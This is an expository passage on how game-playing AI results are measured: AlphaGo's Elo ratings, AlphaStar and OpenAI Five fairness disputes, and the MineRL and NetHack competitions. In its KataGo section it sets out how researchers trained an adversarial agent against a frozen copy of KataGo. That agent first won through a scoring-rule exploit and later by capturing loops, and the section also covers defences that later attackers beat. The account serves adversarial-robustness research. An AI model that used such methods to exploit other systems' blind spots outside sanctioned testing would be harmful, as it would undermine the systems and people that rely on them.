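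Later results settled the question of whether programs had overtaken people. Around New Year 2017, a new version called AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. In May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Then came AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee 100–0, under the time limits used in Seoul and with 4 chips against 48. The same calculation gives a minimum lead for each result:

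| Match | Score | Lower end of 95% interval for win rate | Same, as an Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 28% | −160 |
| AlphaGo Master v. Ke Jie | 3–0 | 29% | −150 |
| AlphaGo Master v. professionals online | 60–0 | 94% | +480 |
| AlphaGo Zero v. the version that beat Lee | 100–0 | 96% | +570 |

AlphaGo's 60–0 record against professionals online is stronger evidence of superhuman play than its matches with Lee and Ke Jie. The win over Ke Jie got far more attention than most of the online games, but on its own it is no better evidence than the match with Lee. Professionals may take online games less seriously than a title match, but that hardly explains sixty straight losses. None of these results shows how much stronger than Lee the 2016 version was, because the later ones came from later programs.

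### Where a rating of 5,185 comes from

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero received a rating of 5,185. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) described this as more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, a 1,500-point gap means the human would score about one point in 5,600 games. Nobody has tested this, and the rating was derived less directly.

Silver and colleagues held a tournament among versions of AlphaGo, with five seconds per move, and computed ratings from the results. Master was rated 4,858, the version that beat Lee 3,739, and the version that beat Fan Hui 3,144. To relate the ratings to human play, they added the results of the matches against Fan and Lee and fixed the ratings of some older programs at previously published values. They explain that without the human results, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

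This bias can arise when a program trains against itself, because each new version practices against its predecessor's particular habits and may beat it more often than its general improvement would justify. If each of ten versions beats the previous one 64% of the time, the ratings rise by 1,000 points in total, but the last version's gain against unfamiliar opponents could be much smaller. The ratings may still rank the versions correctly. Zero beat Master 89–11 in a separate match with two-hour time limits, close to the 87% win rate that their ratings predicted.

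The rating also depends on how much the program searches. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network simply played its top-ranked move and had a rating of 3,055. Search added the other 2,130 points.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) show that such chains of comparison can give ratings more than 600 points apart, depending on which program is used as the link. They wanted to place a copy of AlphaZero that had never played a person on a list of professional players' ratings, so they used older programs with a roughly known human rank as links. Using Pachi gave 3,813, just below the world's top player at 3,845. Using Pachi with ten times as much search gave 3,419, about the level of the top 100. Using GnuGo, a much weaker program, gave 3,174, around the top 300.

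Some rating pools contain no people. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, computed ratings for several models from games they played against one another. It reports a correlation of 0.92 between these ratings and scores on a benchmark named after KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks these models correctly, but the ratings, like those of the chess programs, cannot be compared with human ones.

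All these calculations assume that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90% and C beats A in 90%, and each pair plays equally often. All three players score 50% overall, so they get the same rating. The ratings therefore predict even results for every pairing, although each is actually 90–10. Playing more games would not fix this error, because one number per player cannot represent the cycle.

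Researchers had reason to think this mattered little for strong Go programs, because earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. Wang and colleagues cite that work but found an exception to it.

### An attacker that beats KataGo and loses to novices

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. It was stronger than ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. KataGo's search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked played like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits.

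Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves. The attacker instead learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn in return:

1. The attacker's network started with random settings, so it had no inherited Go skill.
2. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.
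3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network with any position but could not inspect its internal settings.
4. Training used only the attacker's own moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and scattered a few hopeless stones across the rest of the board. KataGo appeared far ahead and passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, but under the computer rules in use, those stones deprived KataGo of the surrounding territory. A Go player could fairly dismiss this as a technicality. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

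They repeated the training against this corrected version and found a real weakness in KataGo's play. The new attacker builds a small group, induces KataGo to surround it with a closed loop of stones, and then gradually surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could usually save its stones with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. Instead it plays elsewhere, often estimating its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the attacker captures the entire loop. Such loops are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging whether the loops are safe.

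The attack works without the corrected passing rule too:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 84%, still well above what any person could expect in normal play. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues let KataGo use a billion visits in five positions from lost games, and it still chose a losing move in every one.

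The attacker itself plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and received a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. The attacker was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

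The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. The attacker's rating would therefore depend almost entirely on which of these opponents it had played. Its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at around 4,500 with only 512 visits, so a rating based on these games would place the attacker above 5,100, more than 1,200 points ahead of the best human, whereas its games on KGS placed it at beginner level.

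Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He then played without computer help against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, and won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs.

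### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such loops. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved versions, and it then won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a loop.

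*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up by a team that included several of the same researchers. They tested three defences to see whether a more serious effort would work. Go looked like a favourable case for defence because the programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the weakness was already known and easy to explain to a novice.

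The first was KataGo's own, with more than twice as much of this special training as before. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new program, built in case the weakness was caused by KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimated that it played at top human level with 32,768 visits.

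The table gives results for attackers trained against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
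| KataGo after nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this. The other attacks were all variations on the loop that differed in size and shape in ways that barely matter to a person. KataGo had learned to handle the loops it had trained on, but not loops in general.

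The defences had some effect. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the nine-round version searched more deeply, and the final-round attacker's 42% is much less than the original attack achieved against an unprotected KataGo. Defending against any single known attack also took relatively little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. But training a new attacker usually took much less computation than training the program it beat. The final-round attacker took 26% as much as the defended program, and the separately trained one less than 5%.

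The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistakes they share. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, training a varied population of players together, or letting the defender keep learning while it is being attacked. The last would remove one of the attacker's main advantages, since in all these experiments the attacker could train against a fixed opponent.

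Some newer work aims to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which an existing agent fails, with the KataGo attack, which needs both reinforcement learning and a computationally intensive search. MADRID does not train an attacker, which could make this kind of testing practical for more systems.

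### Typical opponents and the worst case

One reading of the KataGo results is that the ratings were right. They summarised games against people and programs that try to play Go well. KataGo beats such opponents, and would still beat a professional who had never heard of the loop trick. Players had used it since 2019 as a training partner and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

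The other reading is that "superhuman" was a stronger claim than the ratings could support. The evidence has always supported the claim that the program plays better than any human in ordinary games, and Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games don't refute it. They do refute the stronger claim that no human can beat the program, which is easy to infer from the weaker one.

Game theorists call the worst-case measure *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than it would against perfect play. Nobody can compute it exactly for Go, because the game has too many positions. A successful attack puts a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that exploitability is low. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, the attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly, which made the KataGo versions they faced look fairly safe.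 The final attacker then beat those versions too, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training. A thousand more wins against professionals would be even weaker evidence of low exploitability, since professionals don't normally play like these attackers.

Typical strength is what matters when nobody is trying to make the program fail. For example, *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) uses KataGo to evaluate candidate moves in positions from recorded games, to build a test for language-based Go programs. Positions with loops should be rare enough in such games that an occasional misjudgement would do little harm, and a worried researcher could remove those positions.

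The worst case matters when an opponent can study the program, practise against a copy and gain something by beating it, as in an online tournament with prize money. Wang and colleagues give the example of automated financial trading. A worst-case weakness can also come to affect typical results. Before 2022 almost nobody on a Go server knew about the loop trick, so it hardly affected a program's typical results there. Once the games were public, any reasonably skilled player could learn it, and an unpatched program's old rating became a poorer predictor of its future results.

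Attack results also depend on the test conditions. The attacker that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo could query KataGo's network freely and used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. When Wang and colleagues ran the same attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Those rates are remarkable for a beginner-level player, but someone who tested only those two programs with only this attacker might have concluded that they were fairly secure, even though Pelrine beat Leela Zero without computer assistance.

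## StarCraft II and Dota 2: fair conditions in matches against professionals

Physical speed doesn't matter in Go. A person placed AlphaGo's stones, and nobody thought this affected the result. But StarCraft II and Dota 2 run in real time, so a program that sees more of the map or issues commands faster than a person may win without making better decisions. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five beat leading professionals between December 2018 and April 2019, and much of the dispute that followed was about whether both sides had played under comparable conditions.

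### Hidden maps, real time and teams

StarCraft II is usually played one-on-one. Each player gathers resources with worker units, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one hero with special abilities.

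In both games, players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout and guess what the opponent is doing. They also have far more options than in a board game. A Go player chooses among about 250 moves, roughly 150 times per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, about 20,000 times per game. In StarCraft II, an action specifies which units act, what they do and where, which gives about 10²⁶ possibilities at each step.

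StarCraft strategies tend to beat one another in cycles, so a program that trains only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat older strategies. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a "league", in which some agents trained to beat all the others and some specialised in finding those agents' weaknesses.

### AlphaStar's ten wins

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all five of its games against Dario Wünsch (TLO) and all five against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). All the games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg. DeepMind used a different agent from its league for each game, so neither player could practise against the same opponent twice.

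DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), said the matches took place "under professional match conditions". But AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the whole map, so it never had to decide where to look, while its opponents had to move a camera to see any area in detail. AlphaStar still could not see hidden areas of the map.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that its reaction time averaged 350 milliseconds. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map.

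An average is a poor measure of speed in a fight, however. An agent that averages 277 actions per minute over a ten-minute game takes 2,770 actions in total. It could use 500 of them in a 20-second fight, a rate of 1,500 per minute, and average about 235 per minute for the rest of the game. Battles can decide a game in seconds, and a player fast enough to pull back each damaged unit just before it dies may win with an army that would otherwise lose.

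AlphaStar's speed did vary in this way, exceeding 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second, according to an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen summarised in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*. The human averages were also inflated, because players often repeat commands that have no further effect. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that rapid-fire keys had raised TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

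AlphaStar's fast control may also have affected its strategy. Irpan (2019), a machine learning blogger, noted that AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, units that opponents can normally counter with Immortals, and that this might work only with superhuman control. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought it mostly correct that AlphaStar won through greater speed and accuracy. He also warned that counting actions was not enough to settle the question, because mouse accuracy, camera control and the difference between combat and other actions all matter.

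To test the effect of the camera, DeepMind trained another version that had to move one. It did almost as well as the whole-map version on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version in a live game, using careful scouting and a large army of Immortals. A commenter on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a thread on a StarCraft forum, suggested that 10–0 without a camera and 0–1 with one would be a more accurate headline. That describes the results better, but a single loss does not isolate the camera's effect, especially since the prototype had trained for only seven days.

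### The ranked-ladder test

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's next test, which was much better. AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official server, which pairs players of similar strength.

| | December 2018 matches | 2019 ladder test |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units on the map | Camera that the agent had to move |
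| Speed | Looser limits, with bursts above both professionals | At most 22 actions in five seconds |
| Races and maps | Protoss only, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Opponents | Two professionals who knew they faced AlphaStar | Players matched by the server, who faced an anonymous account |
| Games by the final version | 10 | 90 |
| Result | 10–0 | 61–29, above 99.8% of ranked players |

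The server matched AlphaStar with strong opponents, which helps explain why its 61–29 record looks worse than 10–0. Its ratings on the ladder's own scale were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the top league.

Thirty games per race is a fairly small sample. With 18 wins in 30, the Zerg rating could plausibly be off by about 260 points in either direction. This hardly affects the main claim, since a rating 300 points lower would still have been above 99.5% of ranked players. But AlphaStar's average position was within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, so roughly 135 people could have ranked above it. Scientific American's headline, *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, omitted this, although the line below it correctly said that AlphaStar beat "all but the very best humans".

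The new cap closed most of the loophole in the average. It allowed 22 actions in five seconds, a rate of 264 per minute, or up to 792 on the game's own counter, which may count one AlphaStar action as three. The agent could still in principle use all 22 within a second, but its measured peaks were modest. AlphaStar's highest rate was 571 effective actions per minute with Terran, against 873 for the human players, and 823 with Zerg, against 4,166. The human peak with Zerg equals 69 actions per second, so even the "effective" count must include something other than separate human decisions. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* made a similar point about wasted clicks.

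Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different limits on their actions and tested them against other agents on one map. Halving the number of actions allowed lowered the Elo rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while allowing a tenth as many lowered the rating to 1,145. Agents with no limit were rated 1,392, possibly because they spent more of their training on refining unit control than on learning varied strategies. This is good evidence that the ladder version didn't depend on acting as fast as its limit allowed. It doesn't justify the claim about the December matches, because a different version played those without the later restrictions.

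AlphaStar could still target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person and select units anywhere on the map. DeepMind cited the approval of TLO, who said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman, but by then he was on the team and an author of the paper.

Because AlphaStar played anonymously, opponents could not prepare for it specifically, which made its rating a fairer estimate of its strength in ordinary games. But anonymity also prevented anyone from deliberately probing it for weaknesses over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well it would resist such probing, so the ladder result does not show whether AlphaStar had a flaw like KataGo's.

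### OpenAI Five and its seventeen heroes

OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. Two games, like AlphaGo's short matches, are weak evidence of the size of its lead. Its longer record is more convincing, because it won all twelve games against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list from October 2018 onwards, including the two against OG. It had lost to two professional teams in August 2018, and OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation.

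These wins came in a restricted version of Dota 2. Both teams chose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, and OpenAI removed items that let one player control several units. The smaller pool mattered most during the draft, when teams take turns picking heroes. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, few enough for OpenAI to compute the program's estimated chance of winning with every pair and search for the best picks. With 117 there would be about 22 quadrillion. Irpan pointed out that this approach would not work with the full pool, which would require a learned method.

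OG therefore had to draft from an unusually small pool against a program that could estimate its chance of winning with every line-up. After OG's first pick in game one, OpenAI Five raised its estimate from 52.8% to 65.1%. These were the program's own estimates, but an earlier game suggests that the draft could be decisive. In August 2018 OpenAI let an audience choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up. OpenAI reports that the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

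OpenAI wanted a larger hero pool and spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes. The result against OG therefore can't be extended to the full game, although OpenAI thought the problem was solvable.

From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against the program in an event called Arena. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, many of them probably because they were losing, and OpenAI counted them all as wins. Excluding them lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0%.

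Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams won at least one game. The first was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which needed 45 minutes. One team won ten games in a row, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes this to split-pushing, a strategy in which players attack buildings in different parts of the map at once. This draws the opponents apart and avoids the large group fights at which OpenAI Five excelled.

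Ten straight wins are hard to explain by luck, since even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would manage it only about once in a thousand attempts. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* reports that, according to OpenAI, nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. That may be true, since most teams couldn't copy the strategy successfully within four days. But at least one group of people could beat the program reliably, which its overall win rate of 99.4% obscures.

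Training up to the OG match took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. This counts only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. By then the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the software. It needed only 150 petaflop/s-days, partly because the researchers no longer had to work out the design along the way, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. The second run shows that the training method could succeed more than once, which the match with OG could not show.

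### Seven kinds of fairness

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest between a person and a program can be unequal. It was published before the ladder results, but its framework fits both systems.

| Kind of fairness | AlphaStar on the ladder | OpenAI Five against OG |
|---|---|---|
| Input: what each side perceives | Mostly matched by the camera, though it read lists of units instead of a screen | About 16,000 values at once, some of which people must click to see |
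| Output: how each side acts | Capped rate, with precise commands | Average reaction of 217 ms, with precise commands and no mouse |
| Experience: time spent playing | 44 days of league training with thousands of games in parallel | About 45,000 years of self-play |
| Knowledge: information from others | Imitation of 971,000 recorded human games | Hand-written rules for buying items and a hand-designed reward |
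| Compute | 32 specialised chips per agent in training, one consumer graphics card in play | 770 petaflop/s-days in training |
| Psychology: nerves and fatigue | None | None |
| Common sense: knowledge from outside the game | Only what it could pick up from human play | Almost none |

People have the advantage in common sense, and the programs have it in most other rows. The knowledge row is less one-sided: professionals also study other people's games, but AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used it fully.

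Giving a program a human-like reaction time may not make its reactions comparable to a person's. OpenAI Five's reaction time was close to the 250 milliseconds typical of people in laboratory tests. But Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who watched an earlier version interrupt spells and coordinate abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. A person needs time to notice an event, decide what to do and aim, whereas the program received the relevant values directly and continuously.

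Canaan and colleagues also collected researchers' and journalists' descriptions of game results, without claiming that their examples were representative. The developers of Deep Blue avoided speculating about the future of AI in their paper, while a magazine article headed "Be Afraid" moved from the chess match to machines with consciousness and free will. Another article called AlphaGo Zero "smart and self-aware". Motherboard was dismissive, describing OpenAI's program as "basically cheating" and comparing it to a team with programmable mice and telepathy.

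Researchers also overstated results, though less wildly. DeepMind's explanation of its December wins went beyond its evidence, and Berner and colleagues wrote of "superhuman performance" at Dota 2 when the program could play only 17 heroes. In *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young complained that DeepMind had made the terms of AlphaStar's matches sound more human-like than they were. He did not object to the terms themselves.

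### Whether the advantages should count

Those who want matched conditions argue that StarCraft's designers balanced it around human limits. If one side can control every unit perfectly, some units become much stronger than intended, so a win is weak evidence of better planning. Exact matching is difficult but not always necessary, because researchers can instead make a program slightly slower and less accurate than its opponents. If it still wins, speed and accuracy can't explain the result.

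Others consider speed and experience legitimate strengths. Canaan and colleagues cite an argument that AlphaStar was right to exploit its precise control, because the research is meant to produce systems for practical problems, where speed and accuracy are useful. They also observe that people praise human players for knowing more, calculating further or staying calm, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. A reader of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that players can already click faster than they do in real games, and are limited instead by having to work out what to do. On that view, a program with human-like hands would still make "inhuman" moves because it thinks faster.

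The two sides largely defend different claims. The December matches and the win over OG both support the claim that a system can win under stated rules, where its speed and experience count as part of the system. The claim that a system makes better strategic decisions requires comparable perception and control. AlphaStar's ladder result supports a claim of this kind, but only in comparison with most ranked players, and fast thinking may still explain part of its success. Neither system's results support the claim that it learned as efficiently as a person, which would require comparable experience. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a human being, but narrower claims don't require equality in all seven respects.

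### Later use of the games

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor after these events, and later researchers mostly used StarCraft II for smaller or more controlled tests than matches with professionals. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) reduced the game to short battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. In 2022 the paper introducing a revised version, SMACv2, showed that agents could win many of the original battles fairly often while observing only the time step. This was much the same weakness that the Brute had exposed in Atari, and SMACv2 addressed it by randomising the units and their starting positions. In 2023 DeepMind released AlphaStar Unplugged, a benchmark in which algorithms learn only from a fixed set of recorded human games, which allows a fairer comparison of learning methods than AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did.

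## Research competitions with fixed budgets and hidden tests: MineRL, NetHack and Kaggle

AlphaStar Unplugged made comparisons fairer by giving every algorithm the same recorded games to learn from. Competition organisers can also limit how long a program trains and on what hardware, run the entrants' code themselves, and score it on material that no entrant has seen. MineRL, a series of Minecraft competitions, applied nearly all of these controls, while the NetHack Challenge and most Kaggle contests applied only some.

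### MineRL: eight million frames and a few days of training

In Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world made of blocks, gather materials and make tools. Entrants in the MineRL competition, which began in 2019, submitted programs that learn to obtain a diamond. The player has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and smelt the ore to make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. An agent earned points the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. Everything up to the stone pickaxe was worth 99 points, and a complete run was worth 1,571.

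Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe the first contest. Teams submitted trained agents in the first round. In the second, the finalists submitted only their training code, and the organisers ran it under these rules:

- Experience: at most 8 million frames of play, about 111 hours at normal speed. Teams could also use a shared dataset of human play.
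- Hardware and time: six days on specified cloud machines.
- Starting point: a network with random weights. The organisers deleted every submitted file larger than 4 megabytes to keep out pretrained models.
- Unseen material: new textures (the images that cover the blocks) and altered actions.

MineRL changed the game before retraining, so it tested whether a learning algorithm still worked in an altered game. HackAtari instead tested whether trained agents could cope with changes made after training.

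The winning team, CDS, averaged 61.61 points over 100 episodes, and no team obtained a diamond. CDS had placed fifth in the first round, and none of that round's top three teams was in the final top nine. Either the retraining or the review of teams' code between the rounds could explain this.

For 2020 the organisers cut training to four days on one graphics processor. Some teams had written rules that depended on what the agent was carrying. To prevent this, the organisers encoded the inventory and the actions as lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning, as *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) explains. Agents still saw an ordinary picture of the world. The top score was 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified that team for breaking the rules, which left 39.55 as the best result. Limits on frames and hours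 are easy to enforce automatically, but enforcing a ban on hand-written behaviour requires people to read code, which took the rules committee longer than expected in 2019.

The 2021 contest kept the restricted track and added an open one with no limits on hand-written rules, hardware or training time. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, report the results. Two teams did well in both tracks:

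| Team | Restricted track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| X3 | **76.97** | 442.38 |
| WinOrGoHome | 22.97 | **645.55** |

X3 won the restricted track and WinOrGoHome won the open one. In the open track, WinOrGoHome trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the restricted budget, and designed 20 actions and extra rewards by hand. Its agent obtained 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. X3 wrote rules for everything except chopping down trees, which it left to a learning algorithm, and found diamonds in 10% of runs. Which team had the better method depends on the rules, because the restricted track compared learning algorithms while the open track compared finished agents, including the engineering that went into them.

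Even in the restricted track, teams could spend as much as they liked on experiments before submitting, so a richer team could try more ideas. Each team's official score was that of its best submission, which rewards luck as well as skill. In the open track, WinOrGoHome's final model averaged a little over 560 points, well below the team's leaderboard score of 645.55.

### How later systems obtained diamonds

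Several later systems also obtained diamonds, but under very different budgets.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft using online videos of people playing. Such videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play with recording software and trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer the keys. They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, trained the agent to imitate the labelled play, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Using a mouse and keyboard, the agent obtained diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for human players given the same goal.

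Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used no human data. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a model that predicts what will happen in the game and trains the agent on those predictions. It used the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. Like some earlier researchers, Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break, which helps an agent considerably early in training. With normal controls, chopping one log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions, and an agent that attacks at random half the time would almost never manage that.

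Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained only on recorded play and on games that its own predictive model generated, without practising in the real game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

| System | Practice in the game | Human input | Computing | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL restricted track, 2021 | 8 million frames | Shared recordings | One graphics processor for four days | None |
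| WinOrGoHome, open track, 2021 | 2.5 billion frames | Hand-designed actions and rewards | No limit | 21 in 100 games of up to 15 minutes |
| VPT, 2022 | 14 billion frames | 70,000 hours of video | 720 graphics processors for nine days, before any practice | Almost 20% of ten-minute games |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | 100 million frames | None | One graphics processor for nine days | Every trained agent found one during training |
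| Dreamer 4, 2025 | None | 2,541 hours of recorded play | 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips | 7 in 1,000 one-hour games |

The last column mixes two kinds of result. DreamerV3's figure means that each agent found a diamond at least once in 100 million frames, though it may rarely find one in any given game. VPT's 20% is a success rate per game. Dreamer 4's 0.7% is far lower, but it could not learn from its own mistakes in the game. None of the three later systems met MineRL's limits, so their results don't show how much an algorithm can learn within them.

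Language models have since made the diamond a much less useful threshold. *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, a *Tom's Hardware* article published by October 2026, reports the company's claim that the agents beat the whole game in that time by writing 2,783 programs. They died 605 times on Easy difficulty, and the estimated cost was $520. The information a harness supplies can also change the result greatly. In *EviCraft* (2026), language-model agents played for an hour of game time. With a group of "Flash" models, 32–40% of runs reached a diamond when the agents knew only what they could perceive, and 76–94% did when they also received data on the part of the world that the game had loaded. AlphaStar's whole-map view raised the same problem, although AlphaStar could not see hidden areas.

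### The NetHack Challenge and its hand-written winners

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s that draws its world in text characters. To win, the player has to descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and *ascend*. The dungeon is different every time, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a new one. Even experienced people often rely on guides written by other players.

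*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions. In the final test, each submission played 4,096 games with a rotating set of starting characters, on dungeons the entrants had never seen. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (games won), then by median score, then by mean score. No submission won a game, so the median decided the order.

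Unlike MineRL, the NetHack Challenge didn't limit training. One team trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps on 16 graphics processors. The rules limited only the hardware and time agents could use while playing, so the ranking compared finished agents.

The top three entries in the NetHack competition were all hand-written. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, and its best single game scored about five times as high as the neural entry's best. The neural entry used its network only for fighting and hand-written rules for exploration, eating and other tasks, so the gap between hand-written and purely learned play was even larger.

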